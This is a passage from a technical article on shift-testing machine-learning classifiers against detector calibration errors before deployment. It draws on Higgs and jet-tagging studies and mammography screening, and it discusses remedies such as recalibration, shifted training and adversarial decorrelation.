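| Disturbance | Shared by all events? | Matched in size with noise? | Decision rule fixed? | Would normalisation remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation damage to a pixel chip | Yes, at a given dose | No | Yes | Only an overall loss of charge, not a change of shape |
| Dark pulses in a radiation detector | Mostly | No | Unclear | Yes, mostly, by subtracting the baseline |
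| Gas sensor drift | Within a short period | No | Depends on the method | Only in part |
| Brightness of photographs | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly, if each image has its own average subtracted |
| New mammography scanners | Within one scanner model | No noise test | Yes, until recalibration | Not in the one test that normalised intensity |

The plant-disease classifier is the clearest case of a shift doing more damage than noise, and CLIP is the clearest case of the reverse. In both cases the shift was a change of brightness shared by all images, so being shared does not by itself explain why the results differ. The effect of a shift depends on whether it alters something the classifier relies on. Brightness hardly affects the edges in a photograph, and a raised baseline hardly affects the shape of a pulse. But radiation damage changes the cluster shape, and uneven drift changes the pattern across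 a set of gas sensors.

Variety in the training data matters for the same reason. A classifier is less likely to depend on the exact value of a quantity if that quantity varied within each class during training. The pixel-chip network was trained only on data from undamaged sensors, and the Swiss program was trained on few, if any, images from the scanner on which it performed worst.

In mammography, much of the harm came from the fixed threshold. Most women have no cancer, so a small rise in scores can add many false alarms. The photograph benchmarks have no such threshold, and raising all class scores equally does not change accuracy. Results on these benchmarks may therefore underestimate how much a brightness shift would harm an alarm or screening program that uses the same kind of network.

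## Using shift tests before deployment

Researchers found the threshold problems in the British and Swiss mammography programs by running the software on images from the scanners in question. A developer can look for such problems earlier by shifting nominal test data by the calibration uncertainty. This requires a realistic list of what could be wrong with the future instrument, but no data from it.

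### The procedure

A complete test has eight steps:

1. List every detector quantity that could be wrong, such as an energy scale or the position of a tracking layer. Take its standard deviation from calibration data and note which features it affects.
2. Set a tolerance, which is the largest change in the final result that the user can accept.
3. Freeze the classifier, the preprocessing constants and the threshold.
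4. Move one quantity up by one standard deviation in all events, recalculate every feature that depends on it and run the classifier. Repeat this with a downward move, and then for each of the other quantities.
5. Move several quantities at once, in different combinations of up and down.
6. Replace each shift with random noise of the same RMS size.
7. For every run, record the signal and background efficiencies, the ROC AUC and the final estimate, such as a number of signal events or a recall rate.
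8. Compare the changes with the tolerance.

Setting the tolerance first keeps the tester from choosing one that the classifier happens to meet. All runs should use the same events, so that chance differences between samples do not affect the comparison. The sample also has to be large enough to give the precision needed. For example, measuring a background efficiency of 2.3% to within a tenth of its value takes about 4,300 background events.

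The noise runs help identify the remedy. If only the shift lowers performance, better calibration or a new threshold may be enough. If noise of the same size lowers performance as much, a new threshold will probably recover little of the loss.

### A worked example

Suppose calibration leaves each of the classifier's 100 features uncertain by ±0.1, and all these errors have one common cause. The test sample has 1,000 signal and 10,000 background events. To estimate the number of signal events, the analyst counts the accepted events, subtracts the 228 background events expected under nominal conditions and divides by the nominal signal efficiency of 97.7%.

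| Disturbance | Signal efficiency | Background efficiency | ROC AUC | Estimated signal events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 2.28% | 0.9977 | 1,000 |
| All up by 0.1 | 99.9% | 15.87% | 0.9977 | 2,413 |
| All down by 0.1 | 84.1% | 0.13% | 0.9977 | 642 |
| Independent noise of 0.1 | 97.7% | 2.33% | 0.9976 | 1,005 |

The statistical error of the estimate is about 36 events. If the analyst will accept a systematic error no larger than this, the classifier passes the noise test but fails the shift test. To pass both, it would need a calibration accurate to about 0.006 per feature, some 18 times better than the assumed one. Analysts can work backwards from their tolerance in this way to find how accurate the detector calibration must be.

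The range from 0.13% to 15.9% is an *envelope*, the span between the lowest and highest results in a set of tests. The probability of the extremes depends on how many independent errors the features share. In the next table, the uncertainty is still ±0.1 per feature, but the features are divided equally among one, four or 100 independent calibration constants.

| Independent constants | Typical movement of the score | Background efficiency for a typical movement | Envelope of all combinations |
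|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.13% to 15.9% | 0.13% to 15.9% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.62% to 6.7% | 0.13% to 15.9% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.8% to 2.9% | 0.13% to 15.9% |

The envelope is the same in every row because all the constants could be wrong in the same direction. With four constants, the chance that all of them are too high by at least one standard deviation is about 1 in 1,600. A measurement with a stated uncertainty should therefore use the typical movement. The envelope may be the better guide for an alarm that must never overwhelm its operators with alerts. In both cases, the answer depends on knowing which features share an error, so step 1 deserves particular care.

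A shift of one standard deviation is also a mild test, since about one calibration in three is off by more than that. Doubling the shift can more than double the damage. In the example with one constant, an error of two standard deviations would make the classifier accept half of the background.

### Shift tests in a Higgs measurement

The contest on measuring Higgs boson production, the source of several earlier examples, tested contestants' programs on data with hidden shifts. Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring in *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge*. Each program had to estimate the *signal strength*, the number of Higgs events divided by the number that theory predicts, and give an interval around it. The organisers ran the programs on simulated experiments with unknown values of six nuisance parameters. Three changed the features: the tau energy scale,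 the jet energy scale and the noise in the momentum imbalance, called soft missing energy. The other three changed the number of background events of each type.

A well-calibrated one-standard-deviation interval contains the true value in 68.27% of experiments. The scoring rule rewarded narrow intervals but penalised programs whose intervals contained the true value too often or too rarely. This is a sensible way to set a tolerance for a measurement because it tests the final estimate and its stated uncertainty together. A classifier that responds strongly to a shift may still be acceptable if the analysis detects the shift and widens the interval accordingly. The final round used 1,000 trials of 100 simulated experiments each, and two of the three finalists were too close to rank, so they shared first place.

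*Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* (He, Krause and Wang, 2025) uses the same data to test a classifier under systematic shifts. The data set corresponds to about 966 expected Higgs events among 946,000 background events, so an error of 0.1% in the total background is about as large as the whole signal. The classifier is a graph neural network, which treats the particles of an event as connected points. The team ran it on all 11,849 combinations of 17 tau energy scales, 17 jet energy scales and 41 levels of soft missing energy. Both energy scales ranged from 4% too low to 4% too high, which is four standard deviations each way.

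For each range of scores, He and colleagues plotted the lowest and highest event counts on this grid, and they describe the resulting envelopes as relatively narrow. But the signal is so small that even a narrow envelope on the background can matter. The researchers then used the grid to predict the score distribution for any setting of the three parameters. They fitted the signal strength and all six nuisance parameters together, so the data helped determine the energy scales.

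They also ranked the parameters by how far each one moved the fitted signal strength. The two energy scales had the largest effects, followed by the amounts of two minor backgrounds. Soft missing energy, which adds random noise, had one of the two smallest effects. At realistic sizes, the errors shared by all events therefore mattered more than the noise. Part of the tau energy scale's influence comes from event selection rather than the classifier, because a shift changes how many taus pass the 26 GeV requirement. The ranking also uses the uncertainties that remain after the fit, which has already reduced those on both energy scales considerably.

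In 50,000 simulated experiments, the intervals of He and colleagues contained the true value 67.0% of the time and had an average width of 0.634. The two contest winners had almost the same coverage with narrower intervals, at 0.460 and 0.497, although under a slightly different protocol. A tester with less computing power could use a much smaller scan. When the team reduced the grid from 11,849 combinations to 275, the average width rose only to 0.691 and the coverage fell to 65.7%.

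### Accuracy against robustness at ATLAS

The ATLAS Collaboration's test of top-quark classifiers followed much of the same procedure. The collaboration shifted the calorimeter's energy scale both up and down and kept the larger of the two resulting changes. Noise can be added to a simulated jet but not removed, so the collaboration assumed that a better resolution than simulated would have an effect equal and opposite to that of the added noise.

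The collaboration could check the outcome against real collisions for one simpler network, which uses 15 calculated features. Its measured scale factor differed from 1 by no more than the uncertainty predicted by the tests, as it should, in every range of jet momentum. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement*, a thesis that reports the same comparison, adds that the scale factor was consistently below 1, so the network was less efficient on real jets than on simulated ones. The agreement is encouraging but provides little evidence about detector shifts in particular, because the largest part of the predicted uncertainty came from the simulation of jets.

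The link between better background rejection and larger uncertainties extends beyond top-quark jets. The thesis *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* describes a similar pattern for classifiers of bottom jets. Over several generations, the rejection of light jets improved roughly tenfold, while the gap between real and simulated performance widened. Measured scale factors can correct the resulting bias, but as the ATLAS Collaboration points out, they cannot restore the lost performance.

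In *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025) mapped this trade-off for a range of jet classifiers. They trained each on jets from the simulation program Pythia and measured how much its AUC changed on jets from another program, Herwig. The most complex networks had the highest AUC but also the largest changes, while simple calculated quantities had lower AUCs that changed less.

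The team then used a large and a small network of the same type to estimate the share of quark jets in a mixed sample, with Herwig jets standing in for real data. The correction in the last column uses additional networks that learn how the two simulations differ.

| Network | True quark share | Estimate without correction | Estimate with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50% | 29.6% | 52.9 ± 0.6% |
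| Small | 50% | 33.6% | 47.8 ± 1.7% |
| Large | 25% | 12.5% | 30.5 ± 0.6% |
| Small | 25% | 15.7% | 26.8 ± 1.3% |

Gambhir and colleagues conclude that only the small network is unbiased after correction. This is well supported for the 25% sample, where the small network is off by 1.8 percentage points and the large one by 5.5. For the 50% sample, the errors are 2.2 and 2.9 points, and the small network counts as unbiased mainly because its estimates scatter more. The study supports testing robustness alongside accuracy, but it does not show that small networks tolerate miscalibration better, because it included no detector simulation.

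### Predicting the loss without a shift test

A full shift test takes time, and the tester may not know how the instrument will change. In *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, Baweja (2026) asked whether a classifier's ordinary test results can be used to predict how much performance it will lose. The study simulated 13 detectors of jamming and other interference in satellite-navigation receivers. The shift made the interference weaker and therefore harder to recognise. The AUC fell by 0.002 on average for the mildest shift and by 0.064 for the strongest.

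A simple regression then predicted each detector's loss from statistics of its scores on unshifted data, such as the AUC and the overlap between the two classes. It explained 47% of the variation in the losses for detectors left out of the fit (*R*² = 0.47) and 46% for types of interference left out. The typical prediction error was 0.028, slightly more than the average loss of about 0.024. The method can therefore help decide which of several classifiers to examine first, but it is not accurate enough to predict whether a classifier's loss will stay within a tolerance.

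One of the regression's inputs was a miniature shift test, in which Baweja disturbed the data slightly and measured the response. Leaving this input out lowered *R*² only from 0.47 to 0.45. The most informative warning sign was a high AUC combined with score distributions that overlap in their tails.

The predictions were much weaker on real recordings. In the largest of three field data sets, where the shift was from a stationary to a moving receiver, *R*² was 0.11 for unseen detectors. For unseen types of attack it was −0.25, which is worse than always guessing the average loss. *R*² was also negative in the other two data sets, both small. None of these shifts was a calibration error, and the target was always the AUC, not the efficiencies at a fixed threshold.

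### What rules and standards require

Few official texts prescribe a shift test, though several call for evidence that a shift test could provide. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. The article sets no numerical limits and names no particular disturbance, so the developer has to choose and justify a tolerance.

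The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. The dates that apply depend on the amended text. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so Article 15 does not cover a classifier in a particle-physics analysis.

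ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, published in 2021, gives an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, grouped into statistical methods, formal proofs and empirical trials. A shift test on a labelled sample is a statistical method in this scheme. The document is a technical report, so it contains no requirements for a product to meet.

In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom jointly published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. They say developers should demonstrate performance under clinically relevant conditions, with measurement inputs among the things to consider, and should monitor models in use. The principles are not binding, but a mammography developer would address both measurement inputs and the weakness that appeared in practice by shifting the image properties that vary between scanners and reporting the recall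 rate at the intended threshold.

### Recalibrating the inputs or the threshold

When a classifier fails a shift test, the simplest remedy is to reduce the systematic error. In the 100-feature example, halving the common calibration uncertainty to 0.05 narrows the range of background efficiencies from 0.13–15.9% to 0.62–6.7%. This requires extra calibration work but no change to the classifier.

If the calibration cannot be improved, the user can adjust the threshold after installation by the change in the average score of known background events. With 400 events, this average has a statistical uncertainty of 0.05, so the adjustment would keep the background efficiency between about 2.0% and 2.6% for a uniform shift of any size. Roschewitz and colleagues corrected mammography scores in a similar way.

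Such a correction assumes that only the instrument has changed. If a screening service begins to see more women with a high risk of cancer, the average score will correctly rise, and raising the threshold to compensate would cause the service to miss cancers. A new threshold also cannot restore the order of the scores if the instrument has changed it, which may be why adjusting the threshold only partly helped with the Philips scanner in the Swiss study.

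### Training on shifted samples

A developer can also include shifted events in the training data, so that the classifier learns to rely less on features that may be wrong. Training jet classifiers on gradient-sign perturbations is a similar method. How much training on shifted events can help depends on whether the shift resembles the difference between the classes.

A variation of the 100-feature example shows this. In the table below, some features are higher for signal than for background and the rest are lower, with the same separation in each. The ordinary classifier trains on nominal data. The second trains on data in which all features of an event shift together by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The third ignores uniform shifts completely. The percentages are background efficiencies at a threshold of zero.

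| Features higher / lower for signal | Ordinary: nominal | Ordinary: all up by 0.1 | Shifted training: nominal | Shifted training: all up by 0.1 | Insensitive: either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 60 / 40 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 80 / 20 | 2.3% | 8.1% | 2.7% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 100 / 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% |

When 60 of the 100 features are higher for signal and 40 are lower, a classifier can be made robust to a uniform shift with almost no loss of performance. When all 100 are higher for signal, a uniform shift looks exactly like a more signal-like event. Training on shifted samples then changes nothing, and a classifier that is insensitive to the shift does no better than chance. Only better calibration or a control sample can help in that case.

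The evidence from the Higgs data is mixed. He and colleagues trained their network on 100 differently shifted copies of every event, which took about two days on one graphics processor, and compared it with a network of the same design trained only on nominal events. The robust training did not reduce the AUC on nominal events, which was 0.890 with it and 0.888 without it. But it made the network's scores only slightly more stable. The average distance between the shifted and nominal score distributions fell by about 1% for signal and 4% for the main background.

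The intervals on the signal strength nevertheless shrank from 0.897 to 0.634. The two analyses also used different methods to predict scores between the tested settings, the dense grid in one and a quadratic formula based on ten settings in the other. Because the two networks responded so similarly to shifts, much of the improvement probably comes from the better prediction rather than the training.

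### Penalising dependence on a nuisance parameter

Another approach tells the training program directly that the scores should not move. Wunsch, Jörger and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing the dependence of the neural network function to systematic uncertainties*, add a penalty to the ordinary loss *L*′:

*L* = *L*′ + *λ* · (1/*n*) Σ<sub>k</sub> ((*N*<sub>k</sub> − *N*<sub>k</sub>′) / *N*<sub>k</sub>)².

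Here *N*<sub>k</sub> is the number of nominal events in the *k*-th of *n* score ranges, and *N*<sub>k</sub>′ is the number after the shift. The constant *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The team blurs the edges of the ranges because an ordinary count jumps when an event crosses from one range to the next, which would leave training without a usable gradient.

They tested the method on simulated Higgs events from an earlier contest, with an uncertainty of 3% on the tau momentum. They imitated the shift by giving more weight to events with high or low tau momentum rather than changing the momenta themselves, so they did not have to reprocess the data. This weighting also changes the distributions of features that are correlated with tau momentum, including some that an error in the tau measurement alone would not affect.

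With *λ* = 20, the systematic part of the error on the signal strength fell from 6.6% to 1.8%. The statistical part rose from 13.4% to 19.3%, because the network had largely stopped using the tau momentum, one of the features that best separate signal from background. The total error grew from 15% to 19%, and the significance of the signal fell from 6.7 to 5.2 standard deviations. Wunsch and colleagues acknowledge that using no penalty would have been best for this measurement.

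Which network is better depends on the amount of data, because only the statistical part of the uncertainty shrinks as events accumulate. If the systematic parts stayed at 6.6% and 1.8%, the penalised network would become better with about 4.8 times as much data. In practice the break-even point may be higher, because more data also helps the fit determine the tau energy scale. A smaller *λ* is a compromise, and the team found little loss of significance for values up to about 5.

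### Adversarial decorrelation

The penalty can also come from a second network, the *adversary*, which takes only the classifier's scores as input and learns to predict which shift an event has undergone. The classifier learns to separate signal from background while making the adversary's predictions less accurate. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the scores contain no information about the shift, which physicists call *decorrelation*.

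Blance, Spannowsky and Waite (2019), in *Adversarially-trained autoencoders for robust unsupervised new physics searches*, applied the method to simulated pairs of top quarks. Their disturbance, which they call smearing, is a systematic shift because it raises or lowers the momenta of all jets and leptons in an event together. They made the shift three times the expected uncertainty so that its effect would be easy to see. The ordinary classifier's performance depended strongly on the direction of the shift, because upward shifts made background events look more like the signal, a heavy particle. Adversarial training made the ROC curves for upward, downward and no shift nearly coincide, both for the classifier and for an autoencoder, which trains on background alone. Both adversarially trained models also remained stable under shifts of the expected size.

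The method requires extra training and tuning. Blance and colleagues alternated between training the two networks for 1,000 rounds with the classifier and 1,500 with the autoencoder, and they warn that giving the adversary too much weight severely harms the classification. They shifted only the background. A miscalibrated detector would shift the signal too, so their result does not show that the signal efficiency would stay the same.

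### When decorrelation hides the uncertainty

A classifier that no longer responds to a test shift will automatically pass the test. Whether it has become safer depends on how well the test shift represents the real error. *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (Ghosh and Nachman, 2021) gives two examples in which the classifier had not become safer.

Ghosh and Nachman studied a network that separates jets of W bosons from ordinary jets. Physicists often estimate the uncertainty of such a simulation by comparing two programs, here Pythia and Herwig. At a signal efficiency of 10%, the background rejection of a network trained in the usual way differed by about 40% between the two programs. Adversarial training cut the difference to about 20% but also lowered the rejection. Ghosh and Nachman then tested both networks on a third program, Sherpa, which had not been used in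 training. The difference between Sherpa and Pythia was nearly the same for both networks. An analyst with only Pythia and Herwig would therefore have reported half the uncertainty without having reduced the actual error.

The second example uses a calculation that physicists can do at two levels of precision. They usually estimate the error of the simpler version by doubling and halving an arbitrary constant in it, the factorisation scale. Adversarial training cut the network's sensitivity to this constant by at least half, but it also roughly halved the network's background rejection. The difference between the network's results on the simpler and more precise versions, which is the error this variation is meant to estimate, stayed the same or grew.

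Ghosh and Nachman limit their warning to uncertainties without a clear statistical meaning. An energy scale measured to 1% is a better candidate for decorrelation because its shift describes a real, well-understood error. The warning still applies if the test simplifies that error. For example, a network trained to ignore a uniform rise in all jet energies may respond as strongly as before to a rise that affects only low-momentum jets. A developer who uses decorrelation should therefore keep some shifts out of the training and use them only for the final test.

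### What a passed test leaves unproved

Passing a shift test covers only the errors that the tester tried, at the sizes and in the combinations tried. The ATLAS Collaboration, for instance, assumed that its calorimeter software never merges or splits particles, or at least that this has no appreciable effect. He et al. state that their coverage figures hold only for the contest's six nuisance parameters. An error in the simulated physics could invalidate their intervals without changing the shift test's results.

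Even for the listed errors, shifting each quantity up and down separately can miss a harmful combination, particularly when the classifier has many inputs. Testers can search for the most harmful combination, but these searches often find changes that no calibration error could produce. The sizes of the errors are also uncertain because they describe the instrument at its last calibration, and some effects, such as radiation damage, grow with use.

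The test also assumes that the nominal events resemble those the classifier will process after deployment. If the signal becomes rarer or the background contains a new kind of event, the efficiencies measured beforehand may no longer apply, even with a perfectly calibrated detector. Users can catch some of these changes by tracking the average score of a control sample. They should repeat the shift test whenever the instrument, its software or its calibration uncertainties change.
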